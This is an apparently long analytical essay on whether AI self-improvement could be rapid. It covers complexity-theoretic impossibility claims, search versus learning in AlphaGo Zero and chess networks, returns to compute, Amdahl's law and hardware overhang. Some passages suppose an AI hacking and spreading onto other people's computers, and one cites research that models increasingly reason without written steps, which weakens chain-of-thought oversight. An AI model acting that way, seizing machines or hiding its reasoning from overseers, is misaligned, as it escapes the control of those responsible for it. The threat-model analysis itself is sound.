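In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that nobody can build human-like AI in a realistic amount of time (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and responds to situations in a human-like way.

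The standard Dr. Ingenia has to meet is very low. Suppose each situation has 100 possible responses, 4 of which are human-like. A program that chooses at random picks a human-like response 4% of the time, and she has to do only slightly better. Her margin over chance can shrink as situations become more complex, provided it shrinks no faster than some polynomial, and her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

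The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives pairs of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, with a promise that either some small, efficient program predicts every output perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, the solver could run it on the pairs and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, there would probably be none. The learning method would solve an intractable problem, so no such method can exist.

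Van Rooij and colleagues extend this to modular designs. If engineers could quickly build models of separate abilities and quickly combine them, they could quickly model all of human cognition, which the theorem rules out. So if engineers can build the parts, they can't put them together. This result would be stronger than the sceptics need, because it would rule out slow, part-by-part progress as well as an explosion.

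The proof's weakness is that the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have long known. Human behaviour, however, is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure. For example, people who play chess follow its rules, and natural images have regularities that a learner can use.

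Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that no program can learn to classify these photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Likewise, 3-SAT is NP-complete, but this doesn't make every formula hard to solve, and formulas with two variables per clause are always easy to solve.

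Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that this behaviour contains patterns no method can learn. Guerzhoy considers whether people might produce such patterns by carrying out arbitrary algorithms, including those used in encryption. He thinks this is unlikely to help, because people have little working memory and usually write down the steps, which would make the algorithm easier to learn from the data. He claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is possible.

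Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's own standard, which is to do only slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AIs people build in practice fall short of it and make errors in exponentially many situations. But a language model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens, and one with a loss of 0.8 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 45%. That doesn't make its thinking human-like, but it is hard to see how a theorem that rules out even slight success could be true of human text.

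### Assumptions that fell in 2026

Complexity theorists also study problems that are easy by the standard of P but seem to have no method much faster than the obvious one. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, which the textbook method solves in about *n*² steps. Another is finding the shortest path between every pair of *n* points in a network, which takes about *n*³. For decades nobody lowered either exponent. Researchers assumed that nobody could, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

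*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. It lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude found the original algorithm, which the two researchers simplified and extended. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

The algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast methods calculate the whole product, even if the user needs only a small part of it. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the steps that affect only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other methods and failed.

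For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1.6% less than *n*², even if the new method has no extra fixed overhead. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the new method has no practical effect on an AI's speed for now. It matters more that experts had decades of evidence for a limit that didn't exist, because sceptics of rapid self-improvement often rely on such limits.

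The result also spread quickly. Theorists had shown that many problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths by translating one problem into another. The same translations turned one new algorithm into faster methods for a whole family of problems, including comparing the folded shapes of RNA molecules. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) then found a 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain, and adapted it to finding any odd number of entries that add up to zero. They report that others had improved on the original within days. This counts against the view that each specialised part of an AI will need its own breakthrough, though all the improvements so far are small.

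According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI proved in November that the best possible exponent for multiplying square matrices is exactly 2.25. The best known exponent had been just under 2.372. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a faster method could eventually help AI directly if its fixed costs are low enough. But the proof also limits how much this component can improve, because no later discovery can lower the exponent further.

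### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI had proved a closely related conjecture. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI independently published proofs that VP differs from VNP, answering a question Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The question concerns calculations that use only additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. The determinant has a shortcut, and the new proofs show that the permanent has none.

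Computing the permanent is a counting problem, like exact inference in a Bayesian network, so the result fits the belief that exact inference is hard. But when the table has no negative numbers, a randomised algorithm can approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The hard part is computing the exact answer, as it is for the travelling salesman problem on a flat map.

Experts have drawn different conclusions about P versus NP. After the October result on 3-SAT, Ryan Williams of MIT said that computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP, according to twyman, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought P probably does not equal NP. According to Root.cz, Scott Aaronson wrote after the November proofs that he felt for the first time that a proof that P differs from NP might not be far away. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks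 the results could bring researchers closer to an answer but that finding one will probably require new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

If P equals NP and there is a practical algorithm, the sceptics' claim of hardness in premise 2 is false for every task in NP, including finding proofs of reasonable length. If P differs from NP, the sceptics' assumption is correct, but all the replies about ordinary cases and approximate answers still apply.

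Mathematics is the best test of those replies so far, because finding proofs is hard in general and a computer can check the results. In October and November 2026, AI overturned the assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths and settled Valiant's question, which had been open for 47 years. Root.cz reports that OpenAI published nine more mathematical papers the day after its proof about VP and VNP, including the one on multiplying matrices. Another gives a faster alternative to the fast Fourier transform, the standard method for breaking a signal into frequencies. The new method takes about *n*√(log *n*) steps instead of about *n* log *n*, a figure that had stood for more than 60 years.

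No system could have done this by trying every possible proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, and the paper with Claude's proof about VP and VNP is 70 pages long. Nearly all the narrowing of the search must have come from learned judgement about which steps were worth trying. The worst-case theorems still hold, and some open problems may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. But even on an NP-hard task, AI can have a great deal of room to improve on what people had managed.

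## How learning and search substitute for each other

Under the sceptics' second premise, some modules are fast and have little left to gain, while the rest have to search. Training can move work from the searching modules to the fast ones. A system first searches slowly for good answers, and a network then learns to give similar answers in a single pass.

### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about, learned by repeating three steps.

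First, the network proposes moves by giving each one a probability, and it estimates who will win.

Next, a tree search improves on the proposal. During training, each search ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the search has already explored, at each point taking the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

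*P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the move has led to. A move with a high *P* gets a large *U* at first. *U* shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search keeps trying only moves with a good *Q*. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates *Q* and *N* for every move along the way. The program then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

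Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, but the search found a strong reply to A and spent 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. In the simplest setting, the search's probabilities are the moves' shares of the simulations, 0.25 and 0.75. Finally, training shifts the network's probabilities towards these figures and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. In similar positions the network will then favour B without any search, and the next search can improve on that choice.

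Silver and colleagues gave the finished AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it simply played the network's favourite move. That gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of the version with search, so search still added a great deal of strength. But the network without search was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015, using search on 176 graphics processors.

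The network took longer to learn some skills. A ladder is a sequence of forced captures that can run right across the board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. This may be because following a ladder takes many steps in a row, which are hard to fit into a fixed number of layers.

### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a strong search program's ability a neural network could learn. They took 10 million human games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million weights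 to predict the estimates.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the one with the highest predicted value. It doesn't examine the opponent's replies. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as DeepMind's AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. It can't have solved most of them from memory, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

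The network's rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win. When several moves all look certain to win, the network can keep switching between plans. The team therefore let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, which is a small exception to playing without search.

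A tournament between the programs gives a fairer measure of what search adds.

| Program | Rating of the network alone | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| The 270-million-weight transformer | 2,299 | Not tested (its teacher, Stockfish, rated 2,711) |

The transformer's rating was 412 points below its teacher's. A version with 136 million weights had rated 2,259, so the last doubling in size added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. A better design might help, since they report that transformers from the Leela team play better at a similar size and use less computation. In an example from that team's paper, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), one of these networks finds a long king march made famous by grandmaster Nigel Short, the sort of plan people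 usually credit to looking ahead.

This approach still requires search. The 24 years of Stockfish's computing went into producing the training data, so the developer runs the search once instead of at every move.

### An exchange rate

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this purpose because changing the board size changes the difficulty. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and ran about 700 million matches between them. On the largest board, Jones also varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512.

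Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

Whether extra training or extra search uses less total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose one version takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 1.5 units of search per move, while an equally strong version takes 10,000 units to train and 0.1 per move. The second version uses less compute overall only if the program plays more than about 6,400 moves.

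Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that the two were so interchangeable. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might face.

Even though search can replace some training, the amount of training needed still grows steeply, as sceptics emphasise. Each step up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Hex on boards this small is also simple enough that a perfect player can be trained on a single graphics card in under three hours, and nobody knows whether training and search trade off at the same rate in much harder tasks.

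### What ten times the computing buys

The Global Priorities Institute's case for slow progress relied on evidence that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) provide the figures in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, where they compared each field's performance with the computing it used, in most cases over several decades.

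| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Share of the variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

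Looking further ahead in chess and making a weather model more detailed both require steeply more computation, but for different reasons. A chess program that considers 10 moves at each turn has 10,000 lines to examine when it looks four turns ahead and a million when it looks six turns ahead. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

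Some of the figures are weak. The one for protein folding comes from five programs, and the one for oil comes from BP, the only one of four oil companies with enough data that Thompson and colleagues trusted. In chess, computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so this kind of comparison probably overstates how much hardware contributed. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did so by examining 200 million positions a second. They reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. Those experiments are good evidence that hardware helps, but they don't show how much of the historical gain came from hardware.

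*The Curve of Capability* generalizes this pattern into a rule that each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of capability. In one of its examples, adding half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga in the late 1980s felt about as useful as adding 2,048 megabytes to a PC some 20 years later, because each upgrade doubled the machine's memory. The essay extends the rule to programming, scientific research and the evolution of brains. If the rule is right, an AI that doubles the number of computers it controls by taking over more of them gains about as much capability as it did from the previous doubling, and it must double the number again to gain that much more.

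Go, one of the essay's own examples, doesn't fit a general rule well. In the 1990s the best Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of them gained nothing from faster processors. Programmers then introduced a tree search that used random play, and each doubling of computing began to add rating points. So the gain from each doubling depends on the method, and a system that invents a better method isn't limited to the gains the old one produced.

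### Rating points, odds and money

In games, "the same amount of capability" can mean both a fixed number of rating points and a fixed percentage increase in playing strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that if ratings rise with the logarithm of computing, then playing strength, which determines the odds of winning, rises as a power of computing. The next table applies the 242-point figure to a chess program playing against its original version.

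| Computing | Rating gain | Odds of beating the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

Each tenfold increase raises the rating by the same amount, the odds by more than the previous increase did, and the score by less. Someone could therefore cite the same program as evidence of steady, accelerating or stalling progress.

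The odds in the table still grow more slowly than compute. In Jones's experiments on Hex, ten times the training compute added about 500 rating points, which multiplies the odds by about 18. Ratings in both chess and Hex rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but in terms of odds, Hex has increasing returns and chess has diminishing ones.

BP's success rate could rise by 43 percentage points at most twice before reaching 100%. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling gets 14 points harder each year as companies use up the easy sites, so BP needs roughly twice as much computing every year to keep the same success rate. Still, a 43-point gain would mean about four fewer dry holes for a company that drills ten offshore wells. At the average cost they cite, $650 million per well, that would save about $2.8 billion.

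The same choice affects judgements about language models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* restates the 2020 scaling law by defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. By this measure, doubling training compute makes a model only about 3.5% more accurate, which Forethought describes as extreme diminishing returns. However, small reductions in loss have accompanied very large changes in what models can do.

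An argument about an intelligence explosion depends on another scale, how much each doubling speeds up further AI research. Chess ratings and weather forecasts don't measure this, so the evidence that gains are linear supports premise 3 less than it first appears to, though it doesn't show that returns to research are high either.

### The loop in language models

Developers of language models now use a similar loop. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) describes DeepSeek's use of this training for its R1 model as encouraging "latent search". The model searches in its written reasoning, where it can try an approach, drop it and go back, without a separate tree-search program. Go programs have an advantage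 because the rules always determine who won, whereas many of the questions people ask language models have no automatic checker.

After training, the owner can spend more inference compute on longer reasoning or more attempts, which can also replace some training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller model that uses its inference compute well can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks, but the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks its answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that if a model will make many attempts at each problem, developers should "overtrain" it, which means training a smaller model on more text than the usual recipe recommends, so that each attempt takes less compute.

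### Why extra attempts need a checker

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 10% for two attempts, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. The first few doublings of *n* almost double the chance of success, but once it is close to 100%, further doublings add very little.

But a correct answer among a hundred attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. For a formal proof or a program with good tests, a computer can do this with little computation. Otherwise, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. Suppose that 5% of the attempts are right, 20% make the same mistake and the rest are all different. The most frequent answer will usually be that mistake, and making more attempts makes this more certain. *BatchParScale* (2026) cites a large experiment by Brown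 and colleagues, called Large Language Monkeys, in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising over many attempts, especially in fields with reliable automatic checking.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the value of a checker. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, let six models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other half they received only confirmation that the system had saved it.

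On the Humanity's Last Exam questions that aren't multiple choice, further submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, or on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The models had no tools for the exam questions. They could run code in the other three tests, so they may have been able to do much of the checking there themselves.

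The gains without feedback are also somewhat overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Scores fell on most tests when only the first or last answer counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it.

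### Where the curves stood in 2026

The same experiment tested models with much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. The last column of the table shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
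| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Doubling the number of tokens produced a gain about a hundred times as large on FrontierMath as on HealthBench. The exact ratio is unreliable, since the team used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain on them varied greatly between models. A different way of using the extra tokens might also raise HealthBench scores more. Still, a doubling doesn't seem to produce the same gain on different benchmarks, even when the models and methods are the same.

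Many of the curves had not flattened. McFadyen and colleagues also used data from 71 hacking challenges. All ten models tested on them, released between April 2025 and April 2026, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

Newer models solved more tasks in all six sets that the team analysed in detail, and used fewer tokens to do so in four of them. So training can make further search more productive as well as replace it. In AlphaGo Zero, too, search gets more from each simulation when the network proposes good moves. This counts against the assumption in premise 2 that a hard module's poor returns to computing are a fixed property of the problem. A module that gains little from more computing today may gain much more after its next round of training.

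Search can still take a lot of computation. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports experiments in which models had to find a particular sequence in a long text. The amount of reasoning they needed grew very rapidly as the search became harder. GPT-5.4 did better with a larger reasoning budget, but no budget brought its accuracy on the harder versions up to its accuracy on the basic one. When models failed, they got even the first word of the sequence wrong, so they had trouble finding the sequence, not copying it.

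### Reasoning without written steps

Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, also changes how much the model can do by fast judgement instead of search. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's models get better at reasoning without written intermediate steps as the pretrained model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two fall together. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped.

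Better pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, though fixed depth still limits what the model can do in a single pass. Wang, Low and colleagues expect this to make more intelligent models harder to supervise, because people currently supervise models partly by reading the steps they write out.

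## Running a system of unlike parts on more hardware

The third premise is that extra hardware adds little to the overall ability of a system made of unlike parts. How far this is true depends on how the owner uses the hardware. A thousand times as many machines could run one copy of an AI faster, run many copies at once, run a larger AI, or let the same AI search for longer.

### Four uses for extra machines

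Running a single copy faster is the hardest to do efficiently. Before a language model can produce a token, its chips must read every weight it uses from memory. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. If each weight is one byte, a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second needs about 35 milliseconds (ms) to read them. A thousand chips can split the weights and read them in about 0.035 ms, but they have to exchange results after each of the 93 layers. If each exchange takes 0.01 ms, the exchanges add nearly 1 ms per token, and the thousand chips are only about 36 times as fast as one. This inefficiency makes faster service more expensive for customers. In early 2026, Anthropic offered a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and about six times as expensive.

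Running more copies is easier, because they don't need to exchange data until one of them has something to report. A chip can also read a weight once and use it for many copies at the same time. But each copy needs its own working memory, which stores numbers for every token the copy has read or written so that the chips don't have to recalculate them. This memory can take up a lot of space on a long task.

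A larger model must first be trained, which takes weeks or months, so an AI that had just spread onto many machines would have to wait to benefit from one. Training also commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the training program stores running averages as well as the weight itself. Under the usual recipe, a model trained with a thousand times the compute has about 32 times as many weights, which would be about 90 trillion for a successor to Kimi K3.

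A longer search needs no new weights and can start immediately. With enough machines, a thousand independent attempts take no longer than one. But when each step depends on the one before, extra machines don't help, and a longer search takes more time.

| Use | Memory | Links between machines | Delay before it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faster copy | One set of weights, split among many chips | Very fast, since chips exchange results after every layer | None |
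| More copies | Working memory for each copy, and further sets of weights | Slow links will do between groups of chips that each hold a full set | The time it takes to load the weights |
| A larger model | About 16 bytes per weight during training | Usually very fast during training | Weeks or months |
| Longer search | Space for the candidates | Slow links will do if attempts are independent | None, but long chains of steps take time |

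### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit on running faster in 1967. Suppose a task takes time *T*, and a fraction *p* of that time goes on work that extra hardware can speed up by a factor *s*. The rest of the task takes as long as before, so the new time is (1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* becomes. If a tenth of the time is fixed, the task can never run more than ten times as fast.

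If the parts of a task speed up by different amounts, you can find the new total time by working out the new time for each part and adding them together. Suppose each step of an AI's thinking takes 100 ms, with 40 ms spent on perception and recall, 50 ms on search, and 10 ms on unavoidable waiting, for example for a signal from a distant computer. Its owner then gets a thousand times as much hardware.

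| Part of the step | Time before | Speed-up | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and recall | 40 ms | 10 | 4 ms |
| Search | 50 ms | 1,000 | 0.05 ms |
| Waiting | 10 ms | 1 | 10 ms |
| Whole step | 100 ms | 7.1 | 14.05 ms |

The step is only about seven times as fast, and waiting now takes up 71% of it. If perception could not run any faster, the whole step would be only twice as fast. This supports the sceptics, since one slow part can waste nearly all of the new hardware.

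The owner could instead run a thousand copies of the AI. Each copy would still take 100 ms per step, but together they would complete a thousand times as many steps.

The owner could also keep each step at 100 ms and compare more candidates. In the original 50 ms, the search could examine a thousand times as many, enough for about ten more yes-or-no choices if each one doubles the number of candidates. Faster perception would leave 86 ms for the search, but the extra 36 ms would add less than one choice. The rapid growth in the number of candidates limits the search here much more than Amdahl's law does.

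The law also assumes that the parts run one at a time. If the AI can start perceiving the next scene while it is still searching for a response to the last one, it can finish a response every 50 ms without any new hardware. The owner can then give extra machines to whichever part is slowest. Each response still takes 100 ms, so this helps an AI with a queue of tasks more than one that must react quickly.

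### A mind spread over many modules

*Why AI may not foom* applies Amdahl's reasoning first to a programmer and then to a mind. If the programmer spends 5% of the working day looking through code, a tool that makes this instantaneous speeds up the work by only about 5%. Similarly, if an AI's computation is spread fairly evenly over many modules, upgrading one does little for the whole, and a very large gain requires radical improvements to nearly all of them. With 20 equal modules, for example, making 18 of them a thousand times faster makes the AI only about ten times faster, because the other two still take a tenth of the original time.

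This argument is about upgrading modules one at a time, and it applies less well to hardware, because a faster chip speeds up every module that runs on it. The post's own examples fit this distinction. It cites an estimate that compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster, far less than chips improved. The post suggests that compilers improved slowly because they must handle so many kinds of program, whereas engineers could make transistors smaller without first improving dozens of unlike components.

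For this reason, the post can use Amdahl's law and still assume that doubling an AI's hardware doubles its intelligence. It describes a feedback loop in which an AI with four times the hardware is four times as smart, earns four times as much money and buys more hardware. If intelligence is measured by speed, the assumption is roughly right for small increases in hardware. In the 100 ms example, if four times the hardware makes both perception and search four times as fast, the step takes 32.5 ms, which is about three times as fast. The assumption is badly wrong for a thousandfold increase, which makes the step only seven times as fast.

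The argument also depends on the computation being spread evenly across modules. If one module takes 95% of the running time, making it a thousand times faster makes the whole system nearly 20 times faster. Today's agents depend mainly on one language model, though a slow tool, such as a long program test, can slow them down.

### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software. There would then probably be many such systems as soon as there was one. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, there can be only a few copies at first.

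Better algorithms can create an overhang on machines people already own. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. An equally large improvement in the software for a human-level AI would let a machine that could barely run one copy run thousands.

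Bostrom's case for a fast transition to superintelligence uses this idea. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he treats the rate of improvement as "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. He expected the effort to grow during the transition and thought the resistance would probably fall. An overhang would reduce the resistance because an AI could improve simply by moving onto more machines, but if Premise 3 is true, an AI could not improve that way.

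People also use the term for an overhang before human-level AI, which exists if someone could discover a good enough algorithm before developers have scaled up training as far as they can. Bostrom meant an overhang that matters once a human-level AI exists and has machines to expand onto. *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests separating the two meanings.

Training may create this second kind. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a developer who needs an enormous number of chips to train an AI can use the same chips to run copies of it once training ends.

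The page mainly responds to the overhang argument for building powerful AI early, so that it would use most of the world's computers and leave none spare for a sudden expansion. It argues that an AI that needed that much computing might still discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of smarter systems run on the same hardware. There seems to be room for such gains, since a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. The page adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and later set out to build far more hardware.

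An overhang might not cause a sudden jump, because weaker AI systems would use the same machines first. If a human-level AI can make good use of a million chips, so can the slightly worse one released a few months earlier. Each new system would then improve on a predecessor that already had all the hardware, so progress would be fairly smooth.

This objection is weaker if a single insight determines whether a system can use the hardware well. The earlier system would then have gained little from the million chips, and the first system with the insight would gain a lot at once. Hacking could produce a similar threshold, because an AI just good enough to break into other people's computers could use each one to attack more, while a slightly worse AI would get none.

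The chips are also already in use. In October 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of the chips were serving users, but in the evenings Anthropic trained models on some of them, pausing when demand rose the next day. So chips can move between training and running AI within hours, as the case for an overhang requires. But a new AI that took over all the chips would displace an older one already doing useful work, so the world would gain only the difference between the work of the two.

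### How many copies

A calculation from 2024 shows how many copies there could be. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can generate about 2,000 tokens a second in total when serving many users. If each copy writes 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 copies, and the training cluster can run about 1.2 million.

The calculation counts only arithmetic and leaves out working memory. Suppose a human-level AI has 100 trillion weights of one byte each, and that each copy's working memory takes up 1% as much space as the weights. That is still a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) per copy, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The 24,000 chips could then hold one set of weights and the working memory for only about 1,800 copies. Training a model that size would take a much larger cluster, so the true number would be higher, but it might still be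 far below a million.

The same method gives a rough estimate with newer figures. Albergotti reports that the million Trainium 2 chips could perform up to 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations a second. Kimi K3 takes about 200 billion operations per token. If the chips achieve a tenth of their maximum, they can produce about 625 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 15 million copies at 41 tokens a second each, about the average speed of the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

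Each Trainium 2 chip has 96 GB of memory. If half holds weights and half is left for working memory, the number of copies depends heavily on how much each copy has to store.

| Working memory per copy | Copies the memory can hold | Copies the arithmetic allows | Copies that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 48 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| 10 GB | 4.8 million | 15 million | 4.8 million |
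| 100 GB | 480,000 | 15 million | 480,000 |

These figures are for a model of Kimi K3's size on one company's chips, and a human-level AI could be much larger or more efficient. But even the lowest figure is a very large number of workers to appear at once, so the effect of extra hardware seems unlikely to be small, although copies working on the same research may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments.

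### Computers that are far apart

An AI that spread by taking over other people's machines would have to run on computers in many places. Whether it could run this way depends on how often the machines must communicate.

A single forward pass is poorly suited to being split across distant computers. If Kimi K3's 93 layers were on 93 computers around the world, and a message from one to the next took 50 ms, each token would take more than 4.6 seconds, compared with about 0.025 seconds at 41 tokens a second. Home computers could not avoid this delay by each holding a whole copy, because even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB, about 60 times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. The useful overhang for such a model is therefore mostly in data centres.

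Search is a much better fit. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern notes that search often needs almost no communication if its branches don't affect one another and are about equally promising. Volunteers' home computers helped train the Go program Leela Zero by playing games and sending the results back over the internet. A language model could learn similarly. Copies in many places would attempt problems and return short records of the hard ones to a central site, which would train on these records and send out updated weights.

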